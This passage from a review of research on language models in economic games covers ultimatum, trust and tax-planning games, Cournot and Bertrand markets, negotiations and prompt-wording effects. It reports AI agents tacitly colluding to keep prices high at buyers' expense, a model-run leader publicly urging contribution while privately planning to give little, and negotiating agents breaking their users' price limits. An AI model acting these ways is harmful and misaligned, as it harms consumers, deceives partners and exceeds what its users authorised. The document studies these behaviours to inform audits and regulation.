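A proposer might make a generous offer to avoid rejection or to benefit the other player. Polachek and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. A proposer maximising its own money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. They tested ten models at stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, with 150 replies per condition.

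GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered less. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as dictator. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and it reasoned about how little it could offer without risking rejection.

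Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that offered less do not understand the game's strategic nature. A model might instead deliberately give more to someone who has no power to object. In either case, it is not treating possible rejection as a reason to offer more. The prompt asked for only a number, so models without built-in reasoning had no chance to work through the responder's choice first, and they might do better if they could.

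### When responders reject

Araujo and Uhlig asked models for the smallest share they would accept, without showing them an actual offer. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead presents models with actual offers, repeats each game 100 times, and finds the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time.

This threshold can be converted into a measure of how much a responder dislikes getting less than the other player. In a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player who gets x while the other gets a larger amount y values the outcome at

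x − α(y − x)

where a higher α means a stronger dislike of being behind. Rejecting is worth zero, so a responder who is only just willing to accept a share s has

α = s / (1 − 2s)

A threshold of 10 percent corresponds to an α of 0.125, a threshold of 25 percent to 0.5, and a threshold of 40 percent to 2.

A model's threshold for rejecting offers in the ultimatum game can also depend on its prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested rejected more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The models may have learned this pattern from published results, since the game is so widely studied. A threshold that changes with the prompt makes the responder harder for a proposer to predict.

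An agent that rejects an unfair offer gives up money its user would have received, but the user may not object. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered it no less appropriate for a model acting on someone's behalf to reject an offer than for a human to do so.

### The trust game

In the trust game, the first mover (the sender) chooses how much money to send, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover (the receiver) chooses how much to return. If the sender sends $10, the receiver gets $30 and could return $15, leaving both better off. But a self-interested receiver returns nothing, so by backward induction the sender should send nothing. Here the second mover lacks a way to commit. If the receiver could commit to returning half, the sender would profit by sending everything.

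*Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial. The prompt shows how the partner behaved in earlier exchanges and describes the partner either generically or as a user of an AI assistant. After ten exchanges in which the partner reciprocated, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to a partner described generically but only $3.70 to one described as an AI user. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both.

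Both groups of models sent about $9 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The antisocial models were therefore willing to take the risk, and sent less only when the outcome depended on a person. The prosocial models sent nothing after three exchanges with an exploitative partner but $4.30 after ten, even though the longer record was stronger evidence that the partner would keep the money.

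### A planner that sets taxes

A government that announces tax rates is a leader, and the workers who then decide how much to work are its followers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as both the government and each of 100 workers.

Each worker has a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a persona such as teacher or entrepreneur. Workers choose how many hours to work, and their income is hours times skill. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points a year. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner aims to maximise total welfare, with more weight on workers with low incomes.

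The best tax rate depends on how strongly people respond to it. In a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the optimal rate on an extra dollar of income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + ae)

where G is the weight the planner gives to the welfare of the people affected, a describes the distribution of incomes, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.25 and a is 1.5, the best rate is 50 percent when e is 0.5 and 33 percent when e is 1. The planner in the simulation does not know the elasticity and has to learn from the results of earlier rates.

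The planner learned effectively only when it waited long enough between tax changes. With 8 decisions by each worker per tax year, it reached 62.3 percent of the estimated optimal welfare, compared with 84.9 percent with 64 decisions and 90 percent with 128 or 256. Workers took about 120 decisions to adjust fully to new taxes, so in shorter years the planner evaluated its policy before they had finished responding. The simulations with short years were also shorter overall, but the planner had a similar number of chances to revise its rates, about 39 with the shortest years and 47 with years of 128 decisions.

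The planner also needed instructions in its prompt, both to explore by trying different rates and to exploit what it had learned by settling on the best ones. It reached 84.9 percent of the optimum with both instructions, 77.9 percent without the exploration instruction, and 63 percent without the exploitation instruction.

Karten and colleagues estimated the optimum by search because the Saez formula does not fit workers whose satisfaction depends on their personas. They tried a grid of changes to the planner's own rates and used the best result. The planner's rates raised welfare by 93 percent over actual US rates, compared with 114 percent for the best rates on the grid. The planner therefore achieved about 90 percent of the welfare under the best grid rates, while the US rates achieved about 47 percent. The search could have missed much better tax schedules, in which case the 90 percent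 figure overstates the planner's success. Across this version and a simpler one with three brackets and purely rational workers, the planner fell 10 to 35 percent short of the estimated optimum.

These results show that a small model can improve a policy by trial and error, but give little evidence that it can predict how followers will respond. The prompts provided much of the guidance. The planner's prompt included the best rates found so far, and the workers' prompts indicated whether their last change in hours had helped and whether to work more or fewer hours next. A simple search program with the same information might do as well, but Karten and colleagues compared the planner only with US rates and the Saez benchmark.

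Using one model for every role also makes differences between models hard to explain. Simulations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o reached about 98 percent of the optimum, but the improvement could come from a better planner or from workers who adjusted more effectively. Changing only the planner's model would separate these two effects. Copies of one model may also respond more uniformly than real taxpayers, even with different personas.

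### A leader in name only

A game is not a Stackelberg game just because one player is called the leader. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash for all five players in Port of Mars, a game set in a Mars settlement. Each round, the players meet and then divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and collecting resources that earn them points. If the infrastructure collapses, everyone loses. The prompts made some players competitive and others altruistic.

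The researchers named one player as leader in three versions of the game. Their published results imply that the settlement survived about 83 percent of the time when everyone knew who the leader was, and about 67 percent of the time both when only the leader knew and when everyone except the leader knew. It had survived 81 percent of the time in the earlier games without a leader, so announcing one brought little or no improvement.

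Groups survived less often under altruistic leaders. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that these players were already contributing almost as much as they could, while competitive leaders persuaded others to contribute more. In one game, a competitive leader told the group that the settlement's health came first, then privately planned to contribute very little.

Being named leader did not commit an agent to a contribution, because the leader did not get to contribute first and did not have to do what it had said.

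Real commitment could help the leader at the rest of the group's expense. In the collective-risk dilemma, six players with 40 units each must contribute a total of 120 units or face a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. If the leader commits to giving nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving 24 units each. They would each keep 16 units, compared with an average of 4 if they also gave nothing. The leader would keep all 40, instead of 20 under an equal split.

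### Few tests in sequential markets

Direct tests of language models in sequential quantity or price games are hard to find. In three related studies, the firms choose simultaneously. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes a duopoly among its five games, and *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tests GPT-4 and GPT-4o against several kinds of rival. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies competition in both quantities and prices, and finds that two model-run firms moved towards the Nash equilibrium quantities over ten rounds.

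Other studies are less directly relevant. In the markets Lee studies in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), one model tends to lead prices upwards, but all the sellers set their prices at the same time in each round. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) uses leader–follower theory to manage an agent's resources, not to test how models play.

Moving first can help in a negotiation even when the first offer isn't binding. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), GPT and Gemini models negotiated the price of a camera. Final prices were generally highest when the seller opened at $550, lower when the seller opened at $520, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. Either side could change its offer later, so the result shows anchoring, in which the first number influences later ones, and not that a model can use a binding commitment.

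*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulates a game in which the first mover only sends a message. A manufacturer reports its private demand forecast to a supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. Almost all the models sent higher reports when the true forecast was higher, although the rules did not require honesty.

### What human followers do

Experiments with people show why a model's play as leader cannot be judged only by how close its output is to the equilibrium quantity. *Stackelberg beats cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared markets where one firm chose its output first with markets where both firms chose at the same time. Total output was higher when one firm led, as theory predicts. But when leaders exploited their advantage, followers often produced more than their best response to punish them. Because of this, leaders would have earned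 much more by producing less than the equilibrium quantity.

People also rarely took on the roles of leader and follower when the roles weren't assigned. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) describe an earlier experiment in which firms could choose whether to produce early or late. Only 5.4 percent of observations fitted a Stackelberg equilibrium. About half were simultaneous-equilibrium play, equal collusion, or cases where the follower matched a leader's high output.

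Such matching is costly in the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output and the leader produces 6 in equilibrium. If the follower also produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. If one follower in five matches the leader's output and the others play their best response, a leader that produces 6 earns 14.4 on average. A leader that produces 4.5 earns 16.2, the highest average it can get.

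### How fairness or spite changes the leader's best choice

Followers may depart from their best response for different reasons, and the leader's best choice depends on the reason. For example, if the leader produces 6, a follower who dislikes earning less than the leader, with an α of 0.5, produces 4 instead of 3. This lowers the follower's profit from 9 to 8 and the leader's from 18 to 12, so the gap between them shrinks from 9 to 4. The leader would earn more by producing 4, because the follower would then also produce 4 and each would earn 16.

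A spiteful follower tries to reduce the leader's profit even when it earns at least as much as the leader. If it would give up 0.2 of its own profit to reduce the leader's by 1, the leader's best output is 5.

A follower may also dislike earning more than the leader. If it values each outcome at its own profit minus half of any gap between their profits, whoever is ahead, the leader can safely produce 3 because the follower will match it. Both then earn 18, and this low output is the leader's most profitable choice.

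| What the follower cares about | Leader's profit if it produces 6 | Leader's best output | Follower's response | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit only | 18 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Its own profit, with some spite | 14.4 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Its own profit and not falling behind | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Its own profit and equality | 12 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

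Even a mild dislike of being behind can remove the leader's advantage. Once the strength of the follower's dislike, α, reaches 1/7, the leader can earn no more than the 16 it would get if both firms moved simultaneously and cared only about profit. In the ultimatum game, a responder with this α rejects offers below about 11 percent (1/9) of the total. GPT-5 mini's average threshold was far below 11 percent, and the DeepSeek model's was above it. If these preferences carried over to markets, a leader should produce about 6 against GPT-5 mini but only 4 against the DeepSeek model.

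Nobody seems to have tested whether they carry over. An experimenter could have a program lead and produce 3, 4, 5 and 6 units in separate games, then record how the model responds. To test models as leaders, the experimenter could pair them with follower programs that each use one of the rules in the table, and check whether the model adjusts its output to each one.

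## Competition between model-run sellers

Competing sellers face a social dilemma much like the prisoner's dilemma. Each can earn more by undercutting its rivals or producing more than they do, but all earn less if everyone does so. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome also affects buyers, who pay more when the sellers cooperate.

### Competing on price and on quantity

In Bertrand competition, firms choose their prices at the same time. In the simplest version, they sell identical products and the firm with the lowest price gets every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market of this kind. Each unit costs 0.10 to produce, and buyers want 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36. Two firms choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart and split the sales equally if they tie.

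If both charge 0.36, each sells 500 units and earns 130. A firm that drops its price to 0.347 sells all 1,000 units and earns 247. In general, when both firms charge k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k, while a firm that undercuts by one step earns 13(k − 1). Undercutting pays when

13(k − 1) > 6.5k

so k must be above 2. The two firms are therefore in a Nash equilibrium only when both charge 0.100, 0.113 or 0.126, all close to cost. If their products differ, a firm keeps some customers even when its rival is cheaper, so the equilibrium price is higher.

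In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities at the same time and the market sets the price. In the earlier two-firm example, where the price is 12 minus total output, each firm produces 4 in equilibrium, though both would earn more if each produced 3.

Buyers lose more from this restraint than the sellers gain. A buyer's benefit from a unit is what it is worth to them minus what they pay. In this market, these benefits total half the square of total output, which is 32 when the firms produce 8 units and 18 when they produce 6. Joint profit rises only from 32 to 36, so the sellers gain 4 and the buyers lose 14. Because restraint helps the rival at the buyers' expense, a high cooperation rate is undesirable in a market, unlike in a public goods game.

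Firms can keep prices high without any agreement if they expect to meet again. In Bichler and colleagues' market, suppose both charge 0.36 until one undercuts, and then both charge 0.126 for ever and earn 13 each. By the same calculation as for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by undercutting if

δ ≥ (247 − 130) / (247 − 13) = 0.5

where δ is the chance of another round. Economists call this kind of coordination tacit collusion.

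### GPT-4 duopolies

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) first showed that language models can reach such prices by themselves. Its main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, used GPT-4, the only one of five models that consistently found the most profitable price when it had no competitors.

Two copies of GPT-4 sold slightly different products for 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote notes to itself, which the program included in its next prompt. The models were not told how demand worked or that their rival was a computer, and they could not exchange messages.

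Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for two competing firms, and tested two versions of the prompt 21 times each. Both versions included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. One added a warning against "actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With a unit cost of 1, the one-round equilibrium price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The undercutting version led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The version with the warning led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

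When the two versions competed against each other, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that had led to the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so prices were still well above the competitive level with the newer model.

GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war in its notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of each run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Both changes also erased the model's other notes, but this cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

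GPT-4 did little to punish price cuts. With the prompt that led to higher prices, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 on average, and the effect then faded. At the monopoly price, the published demand function implies that a one-period cut of 0.10 would raise a firm's profit by about 4.3, while a response of this size would reduce its later profits by only about 1 in total. The models therefore seem to keep prices high more because they predict a price war than because rivals actually retaliate, although the average may hide stronger reactions to large cuts.

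### One model, two interfaces

In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues showed that the same model can keep prices high or drive them down through competition, depending on how a seller connects it to the market. They tested two kinds of pricing agent, mainly using Gemini 3 Flash.

The raw-history agent chooses one price every period. It receives a list of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and its prompt emphasises profit. The summary agent assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and a program draws prices from this distribution for the next 25 periods. It receives its average sales and profit at each price it has tried, but not its rival's prices, and its prompt is neutral.

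In the market with identical products, two raw-history agents kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15 percent of the total gains from trade. This implies an average market price of about 0.32. Two summary agents quickly moved towards the equilibrium prices, and buyers kept 95 percent of the gains. A variant of the summary agent that updated every 50 periods had the same profit-oriented prompt as the raw-history agent but was just as competitive as the original summary agent, so the prompt cannot account for the difference.

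To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one part of the raw-history agent at a time, with five runs per version. They used the market with differentiated products and scored prices on a scale where 0 is the one-round equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price left the score near 1. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, as did summarising the history, and doing both lowered it further. The complete summary agent with 50-period updates scored 0.13.

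The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, they discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, whether they chose a single price or a distribution. When they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden, they did so in only 3 to 6 percent. Individual runs varied widely, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but the information an agent received clearly mattered more than the form of its answer.

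### High prices and undercutting in mixed markets

Real sellers are unlikely to use identical agents, so Bichler and colleagues also paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that updated every period. Each of these experiments was run only once, for 300 periods, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

In one run, both agents could see each other's prices. After about 45 periods, prices settled near the maximum of 0.36. Over the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36, even though the summary agent undercut it by one step a third of the time and matched it otherwise. The undercutting gave the summary agent 66 percent of the profit. The raw-history agent still earned about 87 per period on average, compared with at most 13 if both had competed prices down to an equilibrium.

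When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, a cycle developed:

1. The raw-history agent sets a price near the maximum. Bichler and colleagues call this price an anchor.
2. The summary agent charges less and gets all the sales. Its record shows that customers accept high prices, so it gradually raises its own.
3. The raw-history agent briefly undercuts the summary agent to win back sales, then returns to the high price.

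Hiding rival prices lowered the average market price to about 0.26, but this was still more than twice the highest equilibrium price of 0.126, so the market did not become competitive. The summary agent earned 71 percent of the profit, although it had less information.

Adding more sellers did not reliably lower prices. Three-firm markets that included both kinds of agent ended close to equilibrium. But three raw-history agents charged an average of 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and in a market of four, every agent charged 0.36 from period 74 onwards.

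High prices also appeared with GPT-5.6 Terra. Two raw-history agents using this model with medium reasoning alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it, and the average was 0.29.

### Language models against learning algorithms

Sellers already use simpler pricing algorithms, so they will switch to language models only if the models earn them more. Many of these algorithms try different prices and gradually favour those that have earned the most. When Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves, most pairs eventually reached competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

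Algorithms that learn only from their own profits can take 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle. Even 100,000 periods is more than 270 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, or about ten weeks for a website that changes them every minute.

The summary agent took advantage of this slow learning, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still charging too much. Over 2,000 periods against each of four algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit, while buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the gains from trade. Here the agent earned more by competing harder, so a seller's high profits are not evidence of collusion.

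The raw-history agent earned 63 percent of the profit in one run against Exp3, a slow trial-and-error learner. It did worse against coin betting, an algorithm that uses the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting priced just below the agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped charging its high price.

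The raw-history agent also reached high prices against a simple program that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a period without one. From period 3 on, the agent matched the program's price. Each tie gave both firms some sales, so the program kept raising its price and the agent followed. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there.

### Restraint in Cournot markets

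In January 2026, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* reported experiments in which firms chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium, and in all three against a program that played its best response to the previous period's choices.

In nine runs of 300 periods, by contrast, two copies of GPT-4 sometimes produced as little as half the equilibrium quantity, and average prices ranged from about 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the equilibrium price. In markets with five firms of different sizes, the four largest restricted their output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and benefited from the high price. Prices came close to equilibrium when programs that always best-responded replaced the two largest firms, which together had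 60 percent of the market.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied how such restraint develops from round to round. In April 2026, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a Cournot game and a game about sharing network capacity. In the network game, each player bids for capacity, pays its bid, and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each player, a player who bids x against a rival's bid of y gets

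2x / (x + y) − x

In equilibrium, both players bid 0.5 and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they receive the same shares, but each payoff rises to 0.9 and the network operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. As in a market, cooperation between the players harms a third party.

When the model was prompted to maximise its payoff for the current round only, play moved to the Nash equilibrium. Given a prompt to maximise its total payoff over all rounds, the model identified the game as repeated, but it changed its actions slowly and explored cautiously.

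The model clearly cooperated in the network game when given a third prompt, which explained that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together. It also told the model to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited it. As in Kang's experiments, the prompt supplied the cooperative plan, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model would find it without help.

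Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness is central to the model's reasoning. In the transcript they publish, Gemini had bid 0.1 and its rival 0.2. Gemini decided to stay at 0.1 and invite the rival to match it, which would "equalize our profits". It also noted that it was already earning 0.566, up from 0.50, so self-interest alone would have justified the same bid. Stronger evidence for fairness comes from games with several players. The model cooperated when it could see each player's action but played erratically when it saw only the total, even though its payoff depended only on its own action and that total.

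### Fitting equations to the model's restraint

To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues assume that player i acts as if it were maximising

πᵢ + θ Σ πⱼ − (γ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where π is a player's payoff, x is its action, and the sums run over the other players. A θ of 0 means that the player cares only about its own payoff, and a θ of 1 means that it values the others' payoffs as much as its own. A higher γ means that it tries harder to match the others' actions.

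In their two-player Cournot game, a player who chooses x against y gets x(15 − x − y). Both choose 5 in equilibrium, and their joint payoff is highest when both choose 3.75. If γ is zero, a player's choice implies

θ = (15 − 2x − y) / y

where y is the rival's previous quantity. In round 2, one player lowered its quantity from 5 to 4 while the other stayed at 5, which gives the first player a θ of 0.4. By round 5, both had reached 3.75, so θ was 1 for both. One of them raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, which lowers θ to 0.6, and in the last round a player chose its exact best response, for a θ of 0. Gemini 3 Pro's play in Affonso's games followed a similar pattern, and self-interest could explain both.

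The equations describe the model's choices but don't explain why it makes them. Each choice also gives only one equation for two unknowns, θ and γ. When the researchers made the rival jump to 5.625, the model chose 5, which they interpret as θ = 0 and γ = 1, but θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 would fit equally well.

They also propose a rule for how θ changes over time. If players can see each other's actions, the next θ is

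(τ / T) × exp(−λE)

where τ is the number of rounds left, T is the total number of rounds, E is how far the rival exceeded the cooperative quantity, and λ is a constant. This captures the decline towards the end and the loss of trust after a defection. But it cannot produce the early rise from 0 to 1, because τ/T falls from the start. In a ten-round game, it also limits θ to 0.2 in round 9, compared with the estimated 0.6.

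### Intent, learning or interface

An auditor needs to know why a model keeps prices high. The model may be planning to avoid competition, it may not yet have learned the competitive price, or its interface may steer it towards high prices. More than one of these can be true.

Fish and colleagues found the best evidence of something like intent when changing GPT-4's notes about price wars changed its prices. The seller using the model need not share this intent, since no prompt asked the model to coordinate with a rival. A model's assurance that it will not help a seller collude with others is also a poor safeguard. GPT-4 gave a user this assurance in October 2024. Auditors looking for intent could read a model's notes, but the notes may not show what drives its choices. A stronger test would be to make one firm cut its price for one period, then record whether the other retaliates and how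 prices recover.

Slow learning is harder to rule out. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* argues that GPT-4 could compete, because it found the equilibrium against simple programs and usually invested close to the best amount. But the best response is easier to find against a program that always makes the same choice than against another model that is also experimenting. The best investment was also almost always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than the right quantity. If slow learning explains the high prices, they should fall with experience, so auditors need long tests against different rivals. A 50-period test would have missed both the stable high price among four raw-history agents and the collapse of the high price against coin betting.

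Low prices don't require an intention to compete either. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short program that mostly repeats its recent prices, favouring the profitable ones, and occasionally tries slightly higher ones. Its prices closely matched the summary agent's, even though it has no model of its rival.

The experimental evidence for a cause is clearest for the interface, because Bichler and colleagues changed it while keeping the model the same. This finding is compatible with intent, since a model can plan around its rival's reactions only if it has information about them. Auditors should therefore test the whole pricing system and vary what it sees, how often it updates and which rivals it faces. Bichler and colleagues recommend recording the model version, prompt, market data, memory, price recommendations and any human changes. Regulators would also need data on individual transactions,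 because a steady high price and a cycle of undercutting can have the same average.

Online marketplaces could also give sellers delayed or summarised data instead of their rivals' exact prices, but the mixed markets show that this may not be enough. Requiring the largest firms to best-respond worked in the Cournot simulations, but in a real market a regulator would need to know demand and costs to check that the firms were complying.

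### When buyers have agents too

The buyers in these markets can only accept or refuse a price. A buyer with its own agent can bargain, and an agent that is generous to the other side then costs its user money.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. The paper appeared in April, and its design matches that of the Yale analysis covered in December by Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and they could exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 400 of those products, a deal could benefit both sides.

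If the buyer's maximum is b, the seller's minimum is s and they agree on a price p, the buyer's share of the gain is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller gets the rest. The table shows average shares in completed deals, and how often the models reached a deal when one could benefit both sides, in percent:

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
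| o3 | 47 | 98 | 77 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 97 | 73 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 94 | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 94 | 58 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 86 | 58 | 95 |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions fastest and closed the most deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got both the smallest share and the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a high opening offer followed by measured concessions works best. But the five models differ in many ways besides their opening offers, and the prompt advised all of them to open aggressively. Giving one model different opening offers would test the strategy directly.

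*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) instead compared prompts. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the warmer agents did better. The two findings need not conflict, because an agent can write friendly messages while making demanding offers.

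The choice of model may affect negotiations more than the prompt does. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. When Anthropic reran the market with different models and instructions, the model made more difference to outcomes than the instructions did. People who can afford only weaker models could therefore get worse deals. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the sellers'.

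Some agents also broke their users' limits. Bergemann and colleagues ran negotiations in which no deal could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum price in 11.5 percent of those with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone for someone who had hoped to spend $500.

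## How wording, stakes and language change the choice, and what happens inside the model

Bichler and colleagues made a model compete harder on price by changing the market information it received. Models can also respond to changes in a prompt that don't affect the incentives, such as changes to the names of the actions, the units of the payoffs or the language the prompt is written in.

### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

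Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the effect of wording in a paper released in spring 2026 and revised in October. They tested four older open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) In each run, a model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The smallest model had 15 runs and the others had ten each.

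With one-word answers, the three larger models always cooperated and Llama-3-8B almost always defected. Runs at temperature zero gave the same split.

Reasoning made the larger models less consistent. On the distance scale, where 0 is constant defection and 2 is constant cooperation, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.44 with chain-of-thought prompting, with a standard deviation of 0.75 between runs. This wide spread around a low average suggests that most runs ended near constant defection and a few near constant cooperation. The first version of the paper reports that the two largest models came close to constant defection. Li and Shirado found a change in the same direction for GPT-4o in a public goods game.

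Another prompt let the models reason and told them that the opponent would not see their reasoning. With this prompt, the averages were 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.93 for Llama-3-70B and 1.34 for Qwen2.5-72B, again with wide spreads. Ten runs are too few to rank these models reliably.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed one part of the prompt at a time to find out which part led to the cooperation. The larger models kept cooperating when the prompt omitted the Nash equilibrium, when it omitted the game's name, and when it showed rescaled payoffs. In the original prompt, the sentence about the equilibrium also stated that mutual cooperation is better for both players, so its two hints may have cancelled each other out.

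Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation, and the models mixed the two actions instead. At temperature zero, however, Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated in every round.

Swapping the payoffs of the two actions is a more direct way to test whether a model follows the word or the incentives. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller open model Mistral-Nemo. After the swap, "cooperate" is the selfish action and "defect" is the one that helps the other player. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the helpful action in the first round of a repeated game after the swap:

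| Prompt | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, direct answer | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and uses both words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses both words without naming the game | 70 | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| Calls the actions X and Y | 70 | 100 | 90 | 75 |

In the named game, both models chose "cooperate" in every run, before and after the swap, so their choices followed the word rather than the payoffs. In their reasoning, they recommended tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, without checking what cooperating meant in this version.

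With neutral letters, both models mostly chose whichever action helped the other player, in 75 to 100 percent of runs before the swap and 70 to 100 percent after it. The neutral prompt also replaced years in prison with dollars, so the letters may not account for the whole change. Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, including the one between GPT-4o's 70 and 35 percent.

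### Random games with neutral names

Many experiments use the same few sets of payoffs, so a model could recognise the prisoner's dilemma even without the usual words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs from 0 to 9 and named the actions "Circle" and "Square". Six of these games are prisoner's dilemmas.

The next table compares the named prisoner's dilemma with these six neutral dilemmas, using averages calculated from the published results. A model that chose at random would score 1.

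| Model | Named dilemma | Neutral dilemmas, average | Neutral dilemmas, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.19–1.92 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.47–1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.08–0.45 |

Llama-3-8B was closest to equilibrium in the named game but on average furthest from it in the neutral games. Qwen2.5-72B went from always cooperating to mostly defecting. A score of 0.24 corresponds to each copy cooperating in about 12 percent of rounds.

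Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that no model settled into cooperation in any of the six dilemmas, but Llama-3-8B came close in one. Its score of 1.92 in that dilemma means both copies cooperated in about 96 percent of rounds. The model may have preferred one of the two shapes, since it stayed near equilibrium in two of the other dilemmas.

The remaining games test whether the models can find an equilibrium. In six of them, each player has a dominant action, and following it does not leave both worse off. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.04 in these games, so it can usually find a dominant action. In the twelve games whose only equilibrium requires choosing at random, it averaged 0.47 and Llama-3-8B 0.94.

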